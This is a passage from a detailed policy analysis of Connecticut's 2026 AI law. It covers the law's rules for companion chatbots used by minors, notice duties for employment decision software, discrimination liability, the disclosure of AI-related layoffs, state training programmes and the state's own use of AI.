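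Supporters can answer that consumer protection law has always used open terms such as "unfair", and that companies could easily evade a precise list of forbidden phrases. This argument is persuasive for the worst conduct, such as telling a child to hide self-harm from her parents, which anyone can recognise as wrong without a definition. It is less persuasive for praise and emotional support, where there is no clear line between the ordinary behaviour of a friendly assistant and what the law forbids.

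Guidance would help operators understand the terms in Connecticut's law, but sections 4 to 6 do not call for any rules. Operators may have to learn what the terms mean from the first enforcement cases. In Colorado, by contrast, the Attorney General proposed rules on that state's chatbot law in August 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues.

The same difficulty is greater under a New York law that Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. The law lists a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" that a chatbot may not use with a child. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that these include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited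 behavior begins" under the New York law. In Connecticut, a chatbot may still tell a 15-year-old that it is happy to see her, as long as it does not claim to be human or use the feeling to keep her in the conversation. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so a company that serves both states will probably design its chatbot to meet New York's rules.

California adopted a different approach in September 2026, with a law that requires developers to assess the risks to children, show what they have done about them and submit to an independent audit. An audit could reveal a weak detection system before anyone is hurt, whereas Connecticut's Attorney General will usually have to wait for a complaint. The lack of an audit requirement seems a more serious gap in Connecticut's law than its vague wording, which courts can gradually clarify.

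### Can operators tell who is a child?

Section 6 does not require operators to check users' ages. This spares adults from handing over identity documents, but it also gives careless operators a reason not to ask about age, because a company that does not ask has no reason to believe a particular user is a child until the user gives it one. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, though Georgia does so only where this is proportionate to the risk of access to sexual features. Connecticut's Act imposes a similar duty for social media feeds but not for companion chatbots.

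Software that estimates age can misclassify both minors and adults. If an app has 1,000 users, including 100 minors, and the software classifies 90% of each group correctly, it will identify 90 of the minors and miss ten. It will also mistake 90 of the 900 adults for minors, so half of the people it treats as minors will be adults. Those adults would lose features they are entitled to unless they proved their age.

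Even so, Connecticut could have asked operators to consider whether a user is a minor. Users tell a companion app a great deal about themselves, and it seems odd to require the app to recognise a suicidal message but not to consider whether the person writing it is in ninth grade. The phrase "has reason to believe" may have the effect of requiring this anyway if the Attorney General enforces it strictly.

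### Does the law restrict free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the state can forbid people to say or hear, but courts have not settled whether it protects a chatbot's output. In Garcia's case, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review her ruling.

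If chatbot output does count as speech, some of Connecticut's rules are more likely to survive a court challenge than others. Courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is an AI. The Supreme Court has also let states restrict children's access to sexual material, most recently in 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. But in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, and rejected the idea that a state may freely decide which ideas children can encounter.

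The ban on romantic interaction is therefore the most open to legal challenge, because it covers conversations with nothing sexual in them. A teenager who asks a chatbot to play Romeo to her Juliet for a school project is having a romantic interaction of a sort. The state's best reply is that the Act regulates how a product interacts with its customer and leaves the teenager free to read or write any love story. The state can also argue that a chatbot that builds a bond with a particular child is different from a book or a game. That distinction is sensible, but it is not yet clear that the Supreme Court would accept it.

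### Could young people lose useful help?

Some young people find chatbots helpful when they are upset. A second study by McBain and colleagues, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025), surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13% had used AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those said the advice had helped. People can find bad advice helpful, and the survey did not measure whether they got better. But many teenagers have no therapist, and some have nobody else to talk to late at night.

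This worry is more serious because the Act defines mental health services to include counselling, peer support and "crisis intervention". A general assistant that talks a 15-year-old through a panic attack might be providing one of these, which it is not allowed to offer to a minor. A cautious operator could program it to give only the 988 number, and a frightened teenager might take that as a rejection.

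The Act does not require this. The definition refers to treating a patient's "psychiatric disability", which does not include ordinary sadness or exam nerves, and section 6 does not forbid kindness. Minors can still use companions designed for mental health on the conditions described above. But if the Attorney General's first cases are against chatbots that comforted children clumsily, rather than ones that isolate and flatter them, operators may come to fear similar cases. The simplest way to comply would then be to shut out everyone under 18, including those the chatbot was helping.

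## What must employers do when software helps decide who is hired or fired?

From 1 October 2027, an employer in Connecticut that uses software as a substantial factor in deciding whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss must tell the person so in writing before it decides. The employer does not have to test the software for bias, give reasons for its decision or let anyone appeal. But since 1 October 2026, employers have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination complaint by blaming the software. These rules are in sections 7 to 14 of the Act and have no exemption for small firms.

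### Which software counts?

The law defines an employment decision tool as any technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, that is a "substantial factor" in a decision about someone's employment. A factor is substantial if it "meaningfully alters the outcome" of the decision.

This definition does not mention AI, so an old program that rejects every application lacking the word "forklift" could meet it. The Act excludes spreadsheets, databases and calculators only if they do not make or materially influence the decision, so a spreadsheet formula that ranks applicants by years of experience could also count.

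The rules cover decisions to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, renew a contract, choose people for training, or set the terms of a job, which probably include pay. They do not cover minor changes to someone's tasks or hours, or decisions about health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring. CBIA warned its members in April 2026 that scheduling algorithms might be covered, but that is unlikely if the software only assigns shifts.

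The exclusion for productivity monitoring may matter more. Suppose a warehouse's software counts the items each worker packs, and the manager dismisses the slowest 5%. These dismissals are based on a computed score, but the employer could argue that they are exempt because they are also decisions about productivity monitoring, and the exclusion applies to "any such decision", including a dismissal. The better reading is that employers may monitor output without notice but must give notice before using the results to dismiss someone. Otherwise the exclusion would remove much of the Act's coverage of discipline and dismissal.

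Workers' representatives are especially worried about this kind of software. A Teamsters organiser, testifying on a separate bill, described drivers who work with a camera pointed at their faces while software scores their movements on a dashboard they never see (Labor and Public Employees Committee, *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees*, 2026).

The rules may also not cover tools that recruiters use to rank candidates they find online, if those tools use only public professional profiles. The Act uses the definition of personal data in the state's privacy law, which excludes publicly available information.

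### 400 applicants for five jobs

Suppose 400 people apply for five customer service jobs at an insurance company in Hartford. Software compares each application with the job description and ranks all 400. A recruiter reads the top 40 and hires five of them.

The ranking is almost certainly a substantial factor. It ended the chances of 360 people whose applications nobody read, and it raised the other 40's average chance of a job from 5 in 400 (1.25%) to 5 in 40 (12.5%). In practice the company has to notify all 400, because the notice is due before the decision, when the company does not yet know how each person will rank. This is true even though the company could argue that the software made no difference to someone ranked 395th, because she had no relevant experience and would have failed anyway.

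The answer is less certain if the recruiter reads every application with the software's score beside it. The company could say that she would have chosen the same five people without the scores, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Connecticut's test is narrower than the one in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covered factors "capable of altering" a decision. The scores would easily meet Colorado's test.

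People tend to follow such scores. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones, but they followed severely biased recommendations in up to 90% of cases. An employer that shows its recruiters the scores therefore has a weak case that the scores make no difference.

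If the recruiter reads all 400 applications and makes her choice before seeing the ranking, the company probably doesn't have to give notice. Reading them all at three minutes each would take her 20 hours instead of two, so few companies would buy ranking software and use it this way.

Involving a recruiter does not by itself exempt a company from the rules. NECTA, a trade group for New England's telecoms companies, asked for the rules to cover only decisions that no person oversees, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's record of the March hearing. The legislature did not agree.

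### What the employer must tell applicants

The employer, as the deployer of the tool, must give each applicant or employee a written notice that states:

1. that it has deployed an employment decision tool
2. the tool's purpose and the nature of the decision
3. the tool's trade name
4. which categories of personal data the tool will analyse, and how it will assess them in reaching a decision
5. where those data come from
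6. how to contact the employer

The Hartford company could probably do this in a short paragraph on its application page. The paragraph would name the program, explain that it ranks applicants for interview by comparing the work history and qualifications in their applications with the job description, and give a telephone number. Applicants would not learn their scores, how much weight the program gave each qualification, or whether anyone had checked the program for bias.

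The Act sets no minimum time between the notice and the decision, whereas New York City requires ten business days. A Connecticut employer could apparently give notice on the screen where an applicant submits an application and reject it immediately afterward.

Two official summaries could mislead employers about this duty. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the amended bill applies the notice's list of contents only to decisions that are "not adverse", a limit that does not appear in the Act. The limit would make little sense, because an employer cannot know whether a decision will be adverse before making it. The Connecticut Attorney General's September announcement lists the notice among rights and requirements that begin on 1 October 2026, which is a year too early.

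A separate rule covers tools meant to interact with people, such as a chatbot that conducts a first interview. The employer must tell applicants in plain language that they are dealing with such a tool, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. Several unions and Connecticut Voices for Children objected to that exception. An employer might think its interviewing software is obviously a machine even if an applicant on the telephone mistakes it for a person.

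### What the software's maker must do

Employers often do not know how the software they buy works, so the Act requires the developer to give the deployer all the information it needs for its notices. This duty applies only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence employment decisions. If the Hartford recruiter pastes the 400 applications into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot's maker probably has no duty to give the company this information. The company would still have to explain how the chatbot assesses the data, and it may be unable to do so accurately.

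The developer can also agree to take over the deployer's duties to give notice. The contract must be binding and specify which duties the developer has assumed. This makes sense when applicants apply on the developer's own website. The Act appears to release the employer from any duty the developer has assumed, so if the notices never go out, the Attorney General would have to pursue the developer. The contract cannot transfer the employer's responsibility for discrimination.

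Employers and developers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the other party that they are doing so and on what basis. The explanation of how the tool assesses personal data is the item most at risk of being withheld, and the most useful to an applicant. A developer could describe it only vaguely and withhold the rest as a trade secret. Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's main union federation, called this a loophole and asked the committee to remove it.

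### Does an old tool escape the rules?

The duties apply to a deployer who "on or after October 1, 2027, deploys" a tool, and to deploy means "to put … into use". An employer that has used the same ranking software since 2024 could argue that the duties do not apply because it put the software into use before that date. On that reading, a company that installed a tool in September 2027 might never have to tell applicants about it.

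The wording of the main notice duty weighs against this reading. It refers to deploying a tool to generate an output for a decision about a particular employee or applicant, so the company would deploy its software again each time it ranked people for a new vacancy. The legislature's analysis also supports covering old tools, since it says the duty applies to an employer that "uses" such a tool from October 2027. Exempting old tools would also defeat much of the law's purpose, because most employers that use these tools would already have them. A court would probably apply the rules to old tools, but the legislature could remove the doubt by changing one word.

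An employer that violates these requirements in the first three months, through the end of 2027, may have 60 days to fix the violation under the Act's cure period. It is not clear how an employer would correct a missing notice, since the notice must come before the decision. The employer could change its forms for future applicants, but for people it had already rejected, it would have to reopen the decision. The Attorney General could reasonably accept better forms without requiring employers to reopen past decisions.

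Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice. If they suspect discrimination, however, they can act for themselves.

### What changed in discrimination law?

Connecticut already forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race, age, sex and disability. A person who suspects such discrimination can complain to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, a state agency, and may later be able to go to court. Sections 13 and 14 of the Act add that using an employment decision tool "shall not be a defense" to such a complaint.

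Even before SB 5, an employer could probably not have escaped liability by blaming its software, any more than by blaming a recruitment manual, and the Attorney General had already advised in a February 2026 memo that existing discrimination law covered AI. Illinois has gone further than Connecticut. Since January 2026, it has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, much like the ban that the Senate removed from SB 5. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) therefore overstates the Connecticut law's reach when it describes it as going further than any comparable state law on employers' liability.

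The commission's director, Tanya Hughes, described a more serious problem in her testimony on the separate bill. Courts often ask whether the person who made a decision intended to discriminate, but software has no intentions. Her example was a system that detected that most top performers in science and engineering were men and therefore rejected women, which could happen without anyone at the company wanting it.

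The usual answer is a claim of "disparate impact", in which the complainant shows that a practice excludes one group disproportionately, whatever the employer intended. Connecticut's courts recognise such claims. Suppose that half of the 400 applicants in Hartford were women, but only 14 of the top 40. The software then selected 7% of the women and 13% of the men. The ratio between the two rates, known as the impact ratio, is:

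7 ÷ 13 = 0.54

Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 15, so these figures would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove much. The same ratio across ten vacancies of this size would be very hard to attribute to chance. The employer could still defend the practice by showing that it was necessary for the job.

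A rejected applicant does not have these figures, and the notice does not include them. But she can learn from the notice that software ranked her, and she can ask the commission to investigate.

The Act also allows the commission or a court to consider evidence of "anti-bias testing", including how recent and thorough the tests were, their results and how the employer responded. If the Hartford company had tested the ranking on its own applicants and corrected a problem, that would help the company. A test its supplier ran two years earlier on a different kind of job would help much less.

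This gives employers a mixed incentive to test, although the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it strongly encourages testing. An employer that tests, finds a ratio of 0.54 and keeps using the software has created evidence against itself that it could have avoided by never testing. The separate bill addressed this by requiring the commission and courts to consider a lack of testing too. The Act does not mention a lack of testing, but a court could still draw conclusions from one.

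### The Workday case

The most important lawsuit about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

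Workday sells the software and does not hire the applicants, so the court first had to decide whether Mobley could sue it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, the court kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported.

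On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group and refuse to let the plaintiffs represent wider classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features itself, and that the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

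The dispute over who was scored shows why even a brief notice could be useful. Applicants usually cannot tell which program handled their application or whether the employer had turned on its ranking feature. From October 2027, applicants in Connecticut should receive a document that names the tool and describes its purpose. These notices may be more useful to lawyers and investigators, who can collect many of them, than to individual applicants.

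### Do hiring tools discriminate?

Some language models have shown racial and gender bias when screening résumés in experiments. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan added names typical of white or Black men and women to more than 500 real résumés and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%.

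Other models have shown a different pattern. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five well-known models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models tended to give women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower scores. All these models are now well out of date, but their different results show that an employer cannot infer from research on one model how another will treat its applicants, so it has to test the tool it uses.

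CBIA argues that such technology can reduce bias, and there is evidence for this too. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2023) reports two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Human assessors rated women lower than men when they knew the applicants' sex, but the gap closed when they also saw scores from an AI system. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) covers 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Human recruiters made all the final decisions, and applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a person. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI.

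So the fair comparison is with the recruiters the software replaces, who have their own biases. But a biased program can reject the same person at 100 companies, as Mobley alleges happened to him, whereas a recruiter's bias affects applicants at only one.

### Does telling people help?

New York City has the longest experience with a law like this. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to notify applicants about automated tools, have an independent auditor test each tool every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, like the one in the Hartford example. The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability, so a tool could show no disparities in its audit and still be biased against older applicants.

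Few employers appear to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 with audit reports and 13 with the required notices. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has concluded that it does not apply.

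The city did little to find out. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", Mills reports, and criticised misrouted complaints and superficial checks. The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Weak enforcement undermines the law's fines, which can reach $1,500 a day for each repeated violation.

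Connecticut's definition covers tools that influence a decision without dominating it, which avoids one weakness of New York's law. But employers will still judge for themselves whether their software "meaningfully alters" an outcome. The notices will be harder to study, because employers must give them to applicants but need not publish them. Unless applicants complain or the Attorney General demands records, the public will not know whether a company sends them.

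Notice can also change how applicants behave. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Goergen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people, in which those who believed AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. A company that wanted warm, intuitive customer service staff could receive less honest applications because it had followed the law. This is a drawback of notice, but hiding the software from applicants would be a poor way to avoid it.

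### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 law, the model for much of this debate, took much the same approach to high-risk AI systems as Connecticut's original SB 2. Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026, before it ever took effect.

The table compares both versions with California's privacy regulations and Connecticut's Act. Details of the Colorado revision and California's rules come from *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight. Its account of Connecticut's law includes a right to correct personal data, but that right was in the committee version and is not in the Act.

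| | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 revision | California regulations | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Employment and major consumer decisions | Employment and major consumer decisions | Employment and major consumer decisions | Employment only |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right to correct data | After an adverse decision | After an adverse decision | Yes | No |
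| Appeal or human review | Yes, with human review where feasible | Yes | The business must offer either an appeal or an opt-out | No |
| Risk or impact assessment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 | January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |

Even after being scaled back, Colorado's law gives rejected applicants more rights than Connecticut's does. Suppose the software misreads the dates on a résumé and calculates that an applicant has two years' experience instead of twelve. In Colorado she will be able to see the data, correct them and ask a person to reconsider. In Connecticut she will be told only the program's name and that it considered her work history, so she may never learn about the mistake. Discrimination law will not help her either if the mistake has nothing to do with her race, sex or another protected characteristic.

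### Too weak or too costly?

Connecticut's unions backed a much stronger bill in the same session. Senate Bill 435, as described in OLR's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), would have required an independent bias audit before an employer used a tool and every year afterwards. If a tool had a disparate impact, the employer could not have kept using it unless the labour commissioner approved the employer's corrections. A trained person would have had to review every decision, and rejected applicants could have appealed or sued. The bill also covered scheduling, productivity monitoring and the targeting of job adverts.

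The Labor and Public Employees Committee approved SB 435, the unions' bill, by 9 votes to 4 in March, and the Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 April. The Senate passed SB 5 four days later. LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026) records no further step for SB 435.

Labour and civil rights groups had argued that a right to information is not enough. The ACLU of Connecticut, a civil liberties group, supported SB 435 because algorithms can perpetuate racial bias in important decisions. It wanted audits and human oversight as well as transparency. Hawthorne had asked the General Law Committee to add impact assessments and a right to sue to SB 5, but the employment rules include neither. The evidence from New York supports the unions on enforcement, since a law that depends on one busy public office may have little effect. It gives less support to their case for audits, which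 New York required with little visible result.

Employers made the opposite complaint. CBIA told the General Law Committee that the employment rules were unnecessary because state law already protected employees. After the bill passed, CBIA warned of "increased litigation risk even when using widely adopted human resources software", and said the rules could penalise employers for using common, lawful tools. The first objection weakens the second, because if discrimination by software was already illegal, the Act has not created much new liability. The notices may still lead to more complaints, some of which will be justified.

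The largest cost estimates are for audits, which the Act does not require. CBIA's *Lack of Balance* (2026) estimated that an audit under SB 435 would cost from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Writing and sending a notice should cost far less, particularly when the developer supplies the wording. Employers also won several changes they wanted, and CBIA takes credit for the trade secret protections and the absence of private lawsuits over notices.

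The American Staffing Association raised a stronger practical objection, telling legislators that its members find candidates through online job boards and generally do not know how a board's algorithm chooses whom to recommend. The Act does not make clear whether the staffing agency or the job board is the deployer. If the agency is the deployer, it may have to notify people whom the algorithm passed over and whose names the agency never saw. A small restaurant that hires through a job board could have the same problem and no legal department to resolve it.

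One possible compromise on audits is to test a widely used tool once and share the cost among its users. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so even a $300,000 audit would cost each of them about $26. But Workday argues in the Mobley case that customers configure its features differently. If so, one audit could miss a problem that exists only under a particular employer's settings, and large employers would still have to test the tool on their own applicants.

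## What does it do about layoffs, training and the state's own use of AI?

Besides the rules described above on software that helps employers decide whom to keep, the law addresses jobs that disappear because of the technology itself. Since 1 October 2026, Section 26 has required employers that file a federal mass layoff notice with Connecticut's Labor Department to disclose whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI or another technological change. The disclosure gives the state information but cannot stop or delay a layoff, and it gives workers no extra pay or notice.

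Most of sections 16 to 38 are similarly mild and consist of studies, courses and reports. The main exception is section 38, which restricts how state agencies may use AI.

### Which layoffs must employers explain?

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires an employer with 100 or more full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of large job cuts. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN*, an employer must give notice if, within 30 days, it does one of the following:

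- closes a facility or an operating unit, and 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs
- cuts 50 to 499 full-time jobs that make up at least 33% of the workforce at one site
- cuts 500 or more full-time jobs at one site

Section 26 has no thresholds of its own, so if a layoff doesn't require the federal notice, the employer doesn't have to answer the question about AI either. The examples in the table are invented, and each employer has at least 100 full-time workers unless the table gives a lower number.

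| What the employer does | Federal notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer closes a 60-person call centre after a chatbot takes over its calls | Yes | It closes a unit with at least 50 jobs |
| A firm cuts 50 of the 150 jobs at its office | Yes | 50 jobs are just over 33% of the site |
| A bank cuts 400 of the 2,000 jobs at its headquarters, spread over many departments | No | 400 jobs are 20% of the site and fewer than 500 |
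| A software company with 80 employees shuts down | No | The employer is too small |
| A publisher leaves 200 posts empty as people resign | No | Nobody has been laid off |

The bank and the publisher are the most important omissions, and neither would have to tell the state anything. AI could replace many people doing similar work in large offices, and a company that expects to need fewer people can stop hiring.

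Several small layoffs within 90 days can count as one and so require the notice, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes.

Every employer that files the notice must answer the question, whatever the reason for the layoffs. Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* also treats the disclosure as required whenever a layoff triggers the federal notice. In June 2026, before the rule took effect, G2 Secure Staff gave notice of 100 job losses at Bradley International Airport because it would no longer provide ground handling for Delta (Karashik, 2026, *100 workers at Bradley International Airport to be laid off in August*). If it filed the same notice today, it would also have to answer the question about AI, and the answer would presumably be no.

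### What does "related to" mean?

The Act does not define "related to" or "technological change". The call centre in the table is an easy case, because the chatbot now does the work. A layoff is harder to classify if a company dismisses 60 marketing staff to pay for AI software for its engineers, or because its managers expect AI to make the remaining staff faster next year. In ordinary English both layoffs are related to AI, but an employer could argue that the first was a budget decision and the second was based on a forecast.

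The phrase "the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change" is also ambiguous. A call centre contractor that uses no AI might lose its biggest client because the client has bought a chatbot. The contractor can answer no if "the employer's use of" applies to the whole phrase, but the answer might be yes if "another technological change" stands alone, because the client's chatbot might then count.

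A yes could also mean very little, because it could refer to a language model or a new packing machine. The Labor Commissioner decides the form of the disclosure and could solve some of these problems by defining the terms and asking about AI separately. In late November 2026, the department's public list of what a notice should contain still didn't mention AI. It had only basic items, such as the site, the dates and the number of workers, so an employer that relied on it would leave out the disclosure.

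California's test is narrower. Its Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology has "caused" a layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Employers may find it easier to deny that AI caused a layoff than to deny that it was related to one. But California will publish a statewide summary every quarter after the law takes effect in July 2027, while Connecticut's section 26 does not require the Labor Department to publish the answers.

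### No notices citing AI in New York

New York has asked employers a similar question since March 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) describes it as the first state to do so. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and name the technology. New York's rules also cover smaller layoffs than the federal law does. A cut of 25 full-time jobs can require notice if it affects a third of the site's workforce, and employers must generally give that notice 90 days ahead (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*, 2025).

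The National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies filed notices in New York in a little over a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. On 3 December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) again reported no notices citing AI. It gave no count for Connecticut, where the rule was then two months old.

Automation probably played a part in at least some of the New York layoffs. If it had contributed to the cuts at just one company in 50, and all 160 had answered honestly, there would be about a 4% chance that none of them ticked the box. Employers have also cited AI much more readily elsewhere. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts across the United States, found that employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21% of the total. The figure was 54,694 at the same point in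 2025.

The two sets of figures may differ because employers have different audiences in mind. A company that tells investors it is replacing staff with AI may sound efficient, even if the real reason is falling sales, so Challenger's count probably includes some layoffs that had little to do with AI. On a government form, the same explanation doesn't help the company and may attract attention from reporters, unions and legislators. It could also cause legal trouble, because an employer that blames AI for one layoff will find it harder to argue that another one six weeks later had a separate cause.

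Connecticut employers have the same reasons to answer no, and section 26 neither penalizes a wrong or missing answer nor makes a violation an unfair trade practice. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The state would learn more by asking which tasks the employer has automated and how many of the lost jobs consisted mainly of those tasks. Employers could still give misleading answers, but they would have to make up details rather than just leave a box unchecked.

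Congress has considered a broader approach. A bill by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would compile a public report. House members introduced their own version in June 2026.

### The workforce study

Section 29 could make up for some of these gaps. It requires the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut to study AI's effect on the state's workforce and report to the General Law Committee by 1 January 2027. The institute must assess:

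- which methods exist for tracking AI-related layoffs and displacement in Connecticut
- how AI may affect entry-level jobs, women, and groups that are underrepresented in the workforce
- which data the Labor Department and other agencies already collect that could help

It must also plan for several scenarios, from low to high AI adoption, and recommend a strategy. The strategy must cover what further data the state should collect, how it should report regularly on the subject, and how it should change its training programmes and other policies.

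The attention to entry-level jobs is useful because layoff notices contain almost no information about them. If an insurer would have hired a graduate in 2023 but does not in 2027, that lost job never appears in a notice. Payroll records could show that the insurer was hiring fewer young people, but not why. To find out whether AI was the cause, the institute would need to compare employers that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not, and that comparison could mislead if the heavy users were also losing customers.

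The study will have at most three months of answers under section 26 to draw on, and if New York is any guide, those may contain nothing useful. The Connecticut General Assembly's fiscal note on the amended bill estimates that the institute will spend between $200,000 and $500,000 on a consultant because of the study's scope and short deadline. The study's most useful result might be a better question for the layoff form, which the Labor Commissioner could adopt without a new law.

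### Training for workers, businesses and schools

By 31 December 2026, the board that governs Connecticut's public colleges must establish a "Connecticut AI Academy" on behalf of Charter Oak State College, the state's online public college. Charter Oak and Google already launched an academy with nearly the same name in January 2025, using money the legislature had approved after the 2024 version of SB 2 failed, according to WSHU's *CT AI Academy to expand following high demand* (2025). It teaches adults the basics of AI online for free and gives them a Google certificate.

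Charter Oak State College (2026) reported that about 2,000 people had taken or registered for the course by September 2025, and that more than 3,500 had completed it by the end of March 2026. Completions averaged about 230 a month, which is respectable for a new course, but the total is still fewer than one in 1,000 of the state's residents. The figures also do not show whether the course helped anyone find a job or earn more. In March the college announced an expansion for small businesses and school districts, with two partner organisations and a goal of 10,000 learners over five years, some of them outside Connecticut.

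The Act gives the academy a longer list of duties. The existing course is for people aged 18 and over, but the new academy must also offer courses for those aged 13 to 20. It must teach small businesses and charities to use AI in marketing and management, and show schoolteachers how to use it in class. Some of this was already under way. In 2025, for example, Charter Oak had been considering a teenage academy with the Boys and Girls Club. Section 17 may therefore mainly make it harder for the college to drop these plans later.

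Several agencies must advertise the academy. From 1 January 2027, everyone who claims unemployment benefit will get a notice about it, and the Secretary of the State, whose office keeps the register of businesses, will tell small firms about its courses. Public housing residents and parents in the state's home-visiting programmes will also hear about it. The notice to benefit claimants is the most sensible of these measures, because it reaches people who have just lost a job and costs the Labor Department only $1,000 in website changes. But an introductory course will not by itself prepare a dismissed claims processor for a different career.

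The required school curriculum now includes computer science, with AI as one of its topics. Teacher training courses must already cover computer science, and the Act adds that this "may include" the responsible use of emerging technologies, which leaves the decision to the colleges. The Act also allows an existing state account for computer science education to pay for workforce training, but the account is empty, according to the fiscal note.

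Before Senate Bill 5, a state committee on technology talent had a legal target of at least doubling the number of software developers and certain other technology workers in Connecticut by January 2026. Section 24 replaces that target with the task of developing AI courses by July 2027, on subjects such as writing prompts and marketing for small businesses. The new task has no numerical goal, so it will be harder to tell whether the programme has failed.

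The fiscal note gives no figure for the academy itself, which the legislature had already provided $500,000 a year for two years to expand in 2025. It estimates that the Office of Higher Education will spend $150,000 a year on a contractor for section 31. Under that section, colleges will hold a yearly AI research symposium, match students with industry projects and run a public competition for AI solutions to state agencies' problems. The Act requires the office to do this "within existing appropriations", so the money will have to come from the office's other spending unless the legislature adds more.

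Some smaller provisions are meant to make the state more attractive to AI researchers and businesses. Legislative leaders can ask for an unpaid adviser from the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering to work on subjects such as shared computing power. By 1 January 2028, the state's Chief Data Officer must identify government data that could be useful for AI and publish it, after removing personal information where necessary.

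### How may state agencies use AI?

Connecticut began regulating its own use of AI in 2023. Public Act 23-16 required the Department of Administrative Services, which handles technology and purchasing for other agencies, to inventory the state's AI systems every year. Since February 2024 the department has also had to check systems in use for unlawful discrimination. Section 37 of the 2026 Act keeps both duties and adds to the inventory.

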